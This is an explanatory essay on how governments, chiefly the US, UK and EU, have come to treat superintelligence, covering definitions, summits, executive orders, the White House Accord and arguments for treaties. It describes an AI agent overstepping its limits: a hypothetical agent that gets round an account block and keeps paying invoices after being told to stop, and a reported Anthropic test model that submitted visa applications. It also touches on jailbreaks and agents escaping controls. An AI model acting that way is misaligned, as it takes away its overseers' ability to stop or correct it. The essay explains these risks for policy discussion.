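# Superintelligence as a near-term concern of national governments, and what it asks of policymakers

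## What superintelligence means, and how the word entered government

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all fields. Nobody has built such a system, and researchers disagree about whether anyone soon will. For decades, mainly philosophers, science-fiction writers and a few computer scientists used the word. Since 2023 governments have discussed the idea, at first through related terms such as "frontier AI" and "artificial general intelligence", and in 2026 heads of government began to describe superintelligence itself as near. Governments and their critics disagree about how to respond. Some want to develop it first, some want rules or a treaty, some want a ban, and others think talk of superintelligence misleads policymakers. They disagree partly over facts and values, and partly because officials use the same word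 for different things.

### The vocabulary

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual definition, an intellect that far exceeds human thinkers in practically every domain people care about. Both the margin and the range must be wide. The chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion but can do nothing else, so it meets only the first requirement. A single superintelligence would have that kind of advantage over the best tax lawyer, the best vaccine designer and the best negotiator. The definition does not require consciousness or humanlike motives.

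Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions vary, and some official ones come close to describing superintelligence.

Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence'* describes three levels of AI, from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence, and classes today's chatbots as narrow. That label is an awkward fit for a system that can translate a letter, debug a program and draft a lease. Governments have mostly called such systems "general-purpose" AI and reserved "narrow" for systems built for one use, such as scoring loans.

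A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The newest model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT is an example, but the version it replaced two years earlier no longer is. The term ranks models against each other without comparing them with people, which makes it convenient for diplomats who cannot agree on where the technology is heading.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing more capable successors with little or no human involvement. It is the usual explanation of how AGI would lead to superintelligence. An AI that can do any intellectual job can do the job of an AI researcher, so developers could set thousands of copies to work on building its successor, and each generation might arrive faster than the last. But shortages of chips and electricity, or slow experiments, could hold down the pace however capable the AI systems are. People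 who conclude that superintelligence is near because AGI is near are relying on recursive self-improvement, usually without saying so.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrict or stop an AI system. A simple mechanical example is a car whose cruise control keeps accelerating after the driver brakes. An AI agent told to clear a backlog of invoices would be out of control if it found a way around a block on its account and kept paying them after the finance director told it to stop. Loss of control differs from misuse, in which a person who controls the system uses it to do harm, as when a fraudster writes phishing emails with a chatbot.

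Since 29 September 2026, "Super Intelligence" (SI) has been the US executive branch's official replacement for "artificial intelligence", and it is easily confused with the word Bostrom defined. The order making this change, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives SI the statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-set objectives, so a loan-scoring program from 2015 counts as SI. Specialists use "superintelligence" differently. The word "refers to future AI systems", according to a line from the news site Defense One quoted in The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?*.

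### What AI policy was about before 2023

Almost none of this vocabulary appeared in AI policy before 2023. Legislators and regulators worried about how particular systems affected individuals. They asked whether recruitment software marked down women's CVs, and whether a bank could explain why its program had refused a mortgage. They also asked whether companies were using personal data they had no right to or selling products that did not work as advertised, and whether public authorities had bought fraud-detection software that nobody on their staff could check.

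The answers came mostly through ordinary law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gave people a qualified right not to face significant decisions made by machine alone. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission warned companies against selling biased algorithms and overstating what their AI could do, and New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. The European Commission's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* set out the agenda in one document. IHREC's *Letter to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment*, written by Ireland's human rights commission to lobby its government, lists the guidelines' requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, accountability, and societal and environmental wellbeing.

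The EU's AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, is the fullest legal version of this approach. It sorts AI by use. It bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and treats a longer list as high-risk, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, access to public benefits, policing, border control and the courts. Suppliers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, document their data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the result. Other uses carry light duties or none, so the same image-sorting software can be heavily regulated at a border post and unregulated in a family photo album.

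Classifying AI systems by use makes sense because the harm happens where the system is used, a regulator for that sector often exists already, and an auditor can compare outcomes across groups of applicants. None of this depends on how intelligent the system is. General-purpose models fit this scheme poorly because one model serves thousands of uses, most of which its developer never chose, and because some dangerous abilities, such as finding holes in other people's software, exist before any customer chooses a use. EU negotiators added separate duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

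The older agenda continued. In December 2024, four weeks after another body reporting to Congress had asked it to build a machine that could outthink everyone, a bipartisan task force of the US House of Representatives published a 273-page report on AI. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) describes the report as the product of the task force's search for regulatory standards. The law firm DLA Piper summarised the report's 15 main sections. On government use of AI, the task force advised federal agencies to be "wary of algorithm-informed decision-making".

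### What officials said, and what they meant

The change in official language is usually dated to the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The declaration kept the older agenda, listing fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection among issues that were "critically important", and added the risks of frontier AI. It defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", together with some narrow systems that could do comparable harm. It warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and of the potential for "serious,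 even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not.

The Bletchley Declaration mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its signatories agreed that present models were hard to predict and that later ones would be stronger, but not on where this progress would lead. Scully (2023), the junior minister who reported on the summit to the House of Commons a week later, went no further, saying that the capabilities of powerful systems "will only increase". Bletchley still had more concrete results than most of the statements that followed it. The UK set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that month, with government scientists to test frontier models, and the countries promised another summit in 2024. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* calls AISI the first publicly backed AI safety institute in the world.

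A year later, on 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, released its *2024 Report to Congress*. Its top recommendation was that lawmakers fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb. According to MeriTalk, the report made 32 recommendations, and the commissioners wanted the Pentagon to make the AGI project a national priority.

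In a passage reproduced by The Washington Times (2024), the commissioners wrote that AGI is generally understood as systems at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains", and added that such systems would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. The first half is what most people mean by AGI. The second half matches the definition of superintelligence, except that it omits the word "greatly". So the commission asked for superintelligence, or something slightly short of it, under the milder name of AGI, and a member of Congress who pictured an AI as competent as a good graduate would have misread the request. No such programme followed in the months after. In February 2025, two commissioners interviewed in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) were still making the case to lawmakers.

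The tone turned against talk of safety that same month, when JD Vance, the new US vice president, told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he warns that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry "just as it's taking off". He meant neither AGI nor superintelligence, and he went some way towards ruling them out. AI "will never replace human beings", he said, and industry leaders who feared for workers' jobs were missing the point. Someone could make that claim about employment and still expect very capable machines, but it is hard to reconcile with the ordinary definition of AGI as a system able to do most intellectual jobs.

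Policy followed the direction Vance described. More than 60 nations signed the summit's joint statement, but the United States did not, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Britain also declined, saying the statement lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. That July, the White House published the AI action plan that Vance had said was in preparation.

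Three days after Vance spoke, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as risks the institute will address, and states that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Computing took this as a retreat from the risks of AI towards cybersecurity and crime. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

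Both readings are partly right. The government did put the old fairness agenda outside the institute's remit, and it did add a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. But it kept the concern with loss of control, in plainer words than the Bletchley signatories had used. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Kyle wrote that ministers had to consider that risks would come from malicious users and also "from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Kyle did not mention AGI or superintelligence in any of this. A minister can take loss of control seriously without holding a view on either, since an AI agent needs only enough skill to get round its operators. The AI Security Institute has since moved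 into the Cabinet Office and describes its subject as the risks of "advanced AI", a term that also specifies no level of capability.

Ben Buchanan, Joe Biden's former special adviser on AI, was the clearest of these speakers about what he meant. Klein (2025) interviewed him for a New York Times podcast, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, on 4 March 2025, some weeks after he left office. Buchanan disliked the term AGI but defined it as a system "capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". He doubted that the world would "quite see that" within about four years, but he thought it quite likely that something like it, systems of remarkable breadth that in some cases exceeded people, would arrive during Donald Trump's presidency. The headline is stronger than what he said in the interview. Buchanan was not describing superintelligence, and he was giving his own reading of trend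 lines he had watched from the White House.

Buchanan also gave a reason officials find the subject hard to judge. The Department of Defense had paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, space flight, radar, GPS and the internet, so the government understood those technologies and could shape them. Private companies paid for modern AI, so an official who wants to know what the next model will do has to ask the firm building it. Buchanan no longer held a government post and could not turn his warning into policy. He pointed to one measure from his time in government, Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, but said it had come too late for the administration to build much on it.

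In Europe, the same dependence on outside opinion became a minor scandal. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget on 20 May 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it had not expected machines to come close to human reasoning until about 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said, meaning 2026 (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

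Taken literally, von der Leyen's sentence about AI approaching human reasoning describes something close to AGI but short of it, not superintelligence. Her subject was the EU budget, which she wanted to make more flexible because the EU fixes 90% of its spending at the outset and has less than 4% to move around. She listed AI with storms, floods and heatwaves as things planners cannot foresee. The July proposal was for two trillion euros over 2028 to 2034, and she called it "more flexible" than before in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. It would be a stretch to credit the AI sentence with that flexibility. Euronews (2025) reported that she wanted to repeat and enlarge the model of a €50 billion fund for Ukraine, which had protected aid from national vetoes, and in the speech she relied just as much on the pandemic and the energy crisis.

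The sentence drew attention for its source. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind it and then, The National (2025) reported, accused her of relying on three technology executives, Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sam Altman (OpenAI) and Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia). L'Indipendente's *La Commissione europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025) reports that after about three months officials named the three executives and also Bengio, along with their departments' professional knowledge and the scientific literature. Three of the four named experts ran companies that gain when governments expect rapid progress. More than 70 scientists asked her to retract the statement. In a sensible reply that nonetheless differed from the speech, a spokesperson said the Commission "is not predicting human-level AI next year"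 and was only saying that progress had outpaced older forecasts, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), Shrishak and Birhane, who are among the Commission's critics (Shrishak works for the Irish group), found the same language elsewhere. The Commission's AI Continent plan of April 2025, which covers spending and data centres, expects the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, went further than von der Leyen, saying that machines now surpass humans in "what previously made us unique: our intelligence". Shrishak and Birhane note that he offered no evidence. Of all these officials, he comes nearest to saying that superintelligence already exists.

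### Three claims in one sentence

Officials who speak this way tend to treat three claims as one: that superintelligence is possible, that it is near, and that the state must act now. The US-China commission, for example, defines a machine that beats the best minds at everything and tells Congress to fund a race to it. Its recommendation gives no date, so readers have to assume that the machine is close enough to race for.

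People who think superintelligence is possible argue that brains are physical things, that machines already beat every person at some tasks, and that no known law limits intelligence to the human level. Doubters reply that intelligence may not be a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing, and that success in chess or coding, where a machine can easily check its own answers, may not carry over to fields where results take years to arrive. Even if superintelligence is possible, that does not show when it will be built, just as the possibility of flying people to Mars does not show when anyone will go.

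The claim that superintelligence is near depends on trends and how far they will continue, but most of the dates in circulation are for AI at or near the human level. Klein's contacts in the laboratories spoke of two or three years, and von der Leyen recalled that the EU had once assumed 2050. A forecast for superintelligence has to add the time needed to advance beyond that level, which could be short if recursive self-improvement works and long if it does not.

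The claim that the state must act now depends on separate premises about how long governments take to prepare, how bad a mistake would be and whether waiting closes off options. A person can accept it while rejecting the claim that superintelligence is near, as the Commission's spokesperson did in replying to the scientists that responsible planning "is not guessing the future". A person can also think superintelligence is near and want the state to do very little beyond removing obstacles to its development. Acting could mean funding a race, testing models, banning them or enforcing existing discrimination law.

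The four positions combine these claims differently. The American administration is confident of rapid progress and believes the government's main job is to keep the country ahead of its rivals. Advocates of rules and international agreement think superintelligent machines may arrive before anyone knows how to control them, and want duties in force beforehand. People who want a prohibition can be quite unsure when the machines will arrive, because a ban is only useful if it comes before they do. Those who think the whole framing is misleading deny that anyone has shown superintelligence to be near, and some doubt that the idea makes sense at all. They also want the state to act now, on the hiring software and data centres that already exist.

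## The American administration's case for leading first and regulating little

Donald Trump's administration wants American companies to build the most capable AI before anyone else does, with as few binding rules as possible. Trump gave the reason for hurrying in a social media post on 4 October 2026, quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). He wrote that many people think the technology is "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet". Countries that industrialised late spent generations buying machines from those that had industrialised first, and some lost wars to them. If AI matters more than steam power did, coming second could do a country great harm, and China is the country most likely to overtake the United States. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said, "The risk of not being first is high."

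The case against AI rules predates the talk of Super Intelligence. In his December executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump tied leadership in AI to national and economic security and accused his predecessor of an "attempt to paralyze this industry". A month later the attorney general, Pam Bondi, set up a team of lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. In her memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), she repeated the president's argument that companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" and that 50 different state regimes would be hard to comply with, especially for start-ups.

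Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, makes a narrower argument. At a technology conference in Napa, California, on 4 November, he said the government was trying to create a framework that would give Americans confidence in the companies. The alternative, he said, was "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry", as The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports. His fear about Congress is reasonable as far as it goes. If Congress acts in the weeks after an accident, it will probably write its rules around that accident, and the rules will still bind companies years later, when the models have changed several times. But Michael also concedes that the public wants assurance, and he offers the framework as the way to provide it, so his argument is weaker if the framework reassures nobody.

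His colleagues have made similar arguments. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them on 29 September. Six days earlier, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that might constrain innovation, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). That same week, however, the United States agreed to a dialogue with China on the technology.

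People can accept this case without believing that superintelligence is close, because a technology with large economic and military uses would be worth leading in even if progress levelled off next year. But the case depends on the American lead being small enough to lose and on regulation being burdensome enough to lose it, and officials have mostly asserted these points rather than supported them with evidence.

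### Cyber defence and classified testing

The administration was treating frontier AI as a security problem before it changed its term for the technology. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He credits American success partly to a refusal to stifle AI with "overly burdensome regulation" in the opening section, but concedes that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations". The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), includes the order in a list of achievements that begins with the removal of Joe Biden's AI policies.

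Most of the order concerns cyber defence, and most deadlines in that part were 30 days. The committee responsible for military and intelligence systems had to prioritise defending them, and the Pentagon had to do the same for its own networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, had to issue binding directives to federal agencies. It also had to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

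The Treasury, with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, which AI companies could join voluntarily. Once AI systems can scan enormous amounts of code, several organisations may find the same flaw in the same week, and one of them may announce it before anybody has written a patch. The clearinghouse's job is to divide up the scanning, confirm which flaws are real and decide which patches go out first.

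Section 3, on testing, gave the agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models reach that level. A laboratory finishing a model that is unusually good at breaking into networks can ask the government whether the model qualifies. If it does, the laboratory can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to any other trusted partner. Officials and the laboratory then choose those partners together, perhaps including a power company that could use the model to find holes in its own systems. The laboratory can decline all of this, and the section rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

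The benchmark covers only cyber skills, so a model would not become a covered frontier model just because it could help someone make a pathogen or evaded its operators' instructions. The process is classified, so outsiders cannot check where the threshold lies, and the voluntary framework is not much easier to inspect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House on 4 August, three days after the 60 days ran out, to clear up confusion about how Washington would handle frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy. Their complaint is reasonable, because a laboratory that cannot read the rules cannot easily tell whether they apply to its next model.

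The order also shifted testing towards the intelligence services. The closest American equivalent of Britain's AISI was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, as it was then called), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. The Commerce Department had removed "Safety" from the centre's name in 2025. Under Order 14409, the lead agencies consult NIST and other bodies, but the NSA's director makes the decision.

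The last operative section directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. This covers misuse but not an AI agent that breaks into a system nobody told it to enter.

### Executive Order 14434, section by section

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" on 29 September. The Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes the full text.

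Trump justifies the new name in Section 1. He writes that American scientists named the field 70 years ago and that today's frontier systems do far more than "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", so the old name no longer fits. He credits these systems with amplifying human ingenuity and writes that as they improve they "increasingly represent" a new era, but he does not claim that they outperform people. The section ends with the policy that the executive branch will use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" and "will not acknowledge" the older terms.

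Section 2 of the order applies the policy to letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Agencies do not have to rewrite old regulations, contracts or grants. NIST has posted a notice that it is updating its communications. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute, carries no penalty and places no duties on private companies. The firm does advise anyone bidding for federal work to watch their wording, because officials are not supposed to acknowledge the old terms.

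The definition in section 3 fits poorly with section 1. For now, SI keeps the broad statutory meaning of AI in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), part of a law Congress passed to organise AI research. As Wiley summarises it, the statute requires only that a system with a human-set objective make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment.

A program that suggests what to watch next on a streaming service counts as SI because it meets every part of the definition. It runs on a machine, and people at the company gave it an objective, such as keeping subscribers from cancelling. It predicts which films a viewer will finish and recommends five of them, which changes what appears on the screen, a virtual environment. The program cannot translate a sentence or write code, and it would have qualified 15 years ago. If a federal agency's training website picks courses for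 staff in the same way, and the agency used to call that feature AI, the agency now has to call it Super Intelligence.

The order treats this as a stopgap. Section 3 gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump draft legislation with a federal definition that "reflects the capabilities described in section 1". He had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the old one, and to list the statutes that would need amending. The reference to section 1 suggests a narrower definition, built around frontier systems. The narrower scope could matter more than the name. Wiley expects the rewrite to affect the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards and federal AI research. Only Congress can make that change, and if it simply replaced the broad definition with a narrow one, a law that now covers the film recommender might stop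 covering it.

By early December, apparently no one had publicly reported that Kratsios had submitted the proposal. He may still have met the deadline, because the order directs him to send the text to the president and, as Arnold & Porter note, does not specify whether it will be made public.

Trump has gone much further in public than he did in the order. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considers anyone who uses "Artificial Intelligence" instead of the new term to be "THE ENEMY". On 28 November, the day the definition was due, he attacked the Fox News host Shannon Bream for saying "Artificial". He added that Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reproduces both posts.

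The SEC could push companies to use the new term by issuing staff guidance or questioning those whose filings use the old word, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). A binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details. If a rule followed the current definition, the streaming service would have to tell its shareholders that Super Intelligence picks the films, which would be an odd requirement from an agency that polices companies for overselling themselves.

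### The White House Accord, clause by clause

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Nearly two dozen technology leaders had come to lunch at the White House, but most did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the six companies.

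The Accord's subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text. It begins with the principle that safety is each developer's own job, and that companies should work in ways that earn the confidence of customers and the public. Each company then commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment is how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) during training and deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
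2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, hears from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies agree to meet regularly to set standards as models improve. They accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and say that every company that trains and deploys frontier models should adopt the four layers.

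The first layer goes beyond Order 14409 by adding biological and chemical risks, and its sentence about hacking covers models that act on their own as well as people who misuse them. The structure as a whole resembles financial auditing. Managers of a listed company keep internal controls, an internal audit team tests them, an outside firm audits the accounts, and the board's audit committee hears from all three. In finance, though, the law requires the arrangement, published standards define what the auditor has to check, and a separate oversight board that Congress created in 2002 inspects the auditors.

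The Accord has none of that backing. It names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so one company's audit may be far more thorough than another's. The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers sends their findings to the government or the public. The Accord sets no threshold at which a company must stop training or withhold a model. It also adds no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and is binding only in the sense Trump described, "morally binding."

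A voluntary promise can still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter notes that a signatory that broke its commitments could face a claim for unfair or deceptive practices, and a listed company could face an SEC action if its public commitments misled investors. Customers may write the four layers into their contracts, and courts and insurers may treat them as the ordinary standard of care, even for companies that never signed. These effects are the best argument for the Accord as policy, since they would let standards develop before Congress fixes them in law. However, they would come slowly, and mostly after something had gone wrong.

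### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal policy on the technology. Clayton chairs it and Michael is a vice chair. Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office, also help lead it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, as members too. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump asked it to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies. Clayton's official remit includes "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*.

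The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day window to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That window closes around 12 February 2027, or around 1 February if counted from Trump's announcement. At the meeting, the members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability". The third subject comes close to loss of control, which Order 14409 left out. According to a White House account, the members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

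That week the Force's leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system through which laboratories give the government early notice of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). This could fix one weakness of the Accord, because some information would leave the company. But neither Stan nor the warning mentions a penalty for laboratories that fail to report.

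Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the Accord. Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have long worked under such a body, FINRA, which writes rules, inspects its members and fines them under the SEC's supervision. Clayton knows this model well from chairing the SEC during Trump's first term. FINRA has authority because a broker who leaves it can hardly do business with the public. An AI laboratory that left a similar body would lose nothing comparable unless Congress made membership a condition of operating.

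To build public confidence, Michael promised in Napa that the Force would publish "in the next week or two", or by about 18 November, a list of all the laws and regulations that already apply to AI laboratories. The list does not seem to have appeared by early December. It would probably include the fraud and hacking statutes in Order 14409 and the rules on deceptive practices and misleading investors. A complete list would help the administration's case if it showed that existing law covers most of the harms people fear, but would hurt it if it showed large gaps, such as the lack of any federal law on what a laboratory must do when its own agent escapes its controls.

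The Justice Department has published more than the Force has. On 5 November it announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, a separate body with a similar name. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the department's task force coordinates criminal and civil cases, takes over the work of Bondi's litigation team, acts as the department's main contact with the Force, and advises on legislation that would promote SI "without burdensome regulation".

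On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use SI. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the department's task force, recommended limiting the authority that companies give to SI agents, monitoring the agents' effects in real time and welcoming independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). The guidance creates no new offence, but prosecutors already weigh compliance when they decide whether to charge a company or settle with it, so a firm that refused outside testing might have to justify its refusal. This could give some indirect force to outside testing, a practice from the voluntary Accord.

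STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) warns businesses that guidance on Super Intelligence applies to companies using AI today, not just to a handful of laboratories. The term is defined broadly enough to cover ordinary AI, so a shop whose chatbot handles refunds is within the guidance's scope.

### Is the new name only branding?

Many observers think the new name is meant to make an unpopular technology more appealing. A week before the order, *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described Trump as trying to rebrand AI with an existing technical term. Hindustan Times reported that the change aimed to improve public opinion of AI amid a backlash over electricity prices and lost jobs. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times gave the same motive and added that voters had made clear in the midterm elections that the technology was unpopular.

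Polls show that AI is unpopular. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites figures of 67% who think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% who think it is advancing too slowly. These questions were about the technology and its rules, so they don't show whether the new name has changed anyone's mind. The only evidence on that is anecdotal. Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event, and a Fox News host kept saying "Artificial".

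Trump says the grander name is more accurate, but his order's definition covers even film recommenders. The branding theory also has a weakness, because researchers who fear that AI will escape human control have for years used "superintelligence" to mean what they fear. Someone trying to calm the public would have had safer words to choose from.

Defenders of the administration can reply that its actions matter more than its vocabulary. The director of national intelligence leads the Force, the NSA decides which models count as dangerous, the Accord covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, and the science advisers are to report on control of the models themselves. A government interested only in public relations would not need a classified benchmark. This is a good reply to anyone who doubts that Washington takes frontier AI seriously, but it does little to defend the new name. Order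 14434 does not mention security, and the most concrete security measures date from June, when the official term was still artificial intelligence.

A stronger objection is that almost everything the administration asks of the laboratories is voluntary. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes bipartisan bills in Congress that would require independent audits, incident reports and a means of shutting down dangerous systems. None has become law, though several states have passed rules. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House, so for now Trump can keep the arrangement voluntary.

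## The case for human control through rules and international agreement

The British government, several leading AI companies and many of their employees share much of the Trump administration's optimism about AI, including its expectation of new medicines and economic growth. But they think superintelligence may be near, and that developers should keep building more capable systems only while people can oversee, correct and stop them. A company in a race is badly placed to judge when people can no longer do so, so governments have to set the limit, and because the race is international, they have to set it jointly.

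Darren Jones, a former British Cabinet minister, wants a treaty for "the safe and regulated development of superintelligence" but does not want to ban "innovation or scientific endeavour", according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*. Warnings from researchers at Anthropic prompted him to speak. One of them, Evan Hubinger, rates the risk from current models as low but worries about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement". He believes Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning such a system.

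AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Hubinger sees a greater than 10% chance of AI posing a species-ending risk within ten years. Nobody can check that number, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If the loss would be permanent and the delay temporary, a much smaller chance could justify asking for evidence of control before anyone builds the system. Delay also has drawbacks. A drug might reach patients two years late, or a less careful rival might build the system first, which is the drawback the American administration cares about most.

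Supporters of early rules also point to how slowly governments work. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), worries about "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments" that must respond. The EU's experience supports her concern, since it was still negotiating its AI Act when ChatGPT appeared and disrupted the planned rules. If legislators start work only once a dangerous system exists, they will probably finish too late to affect it.

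### The factory inspectors of 1833

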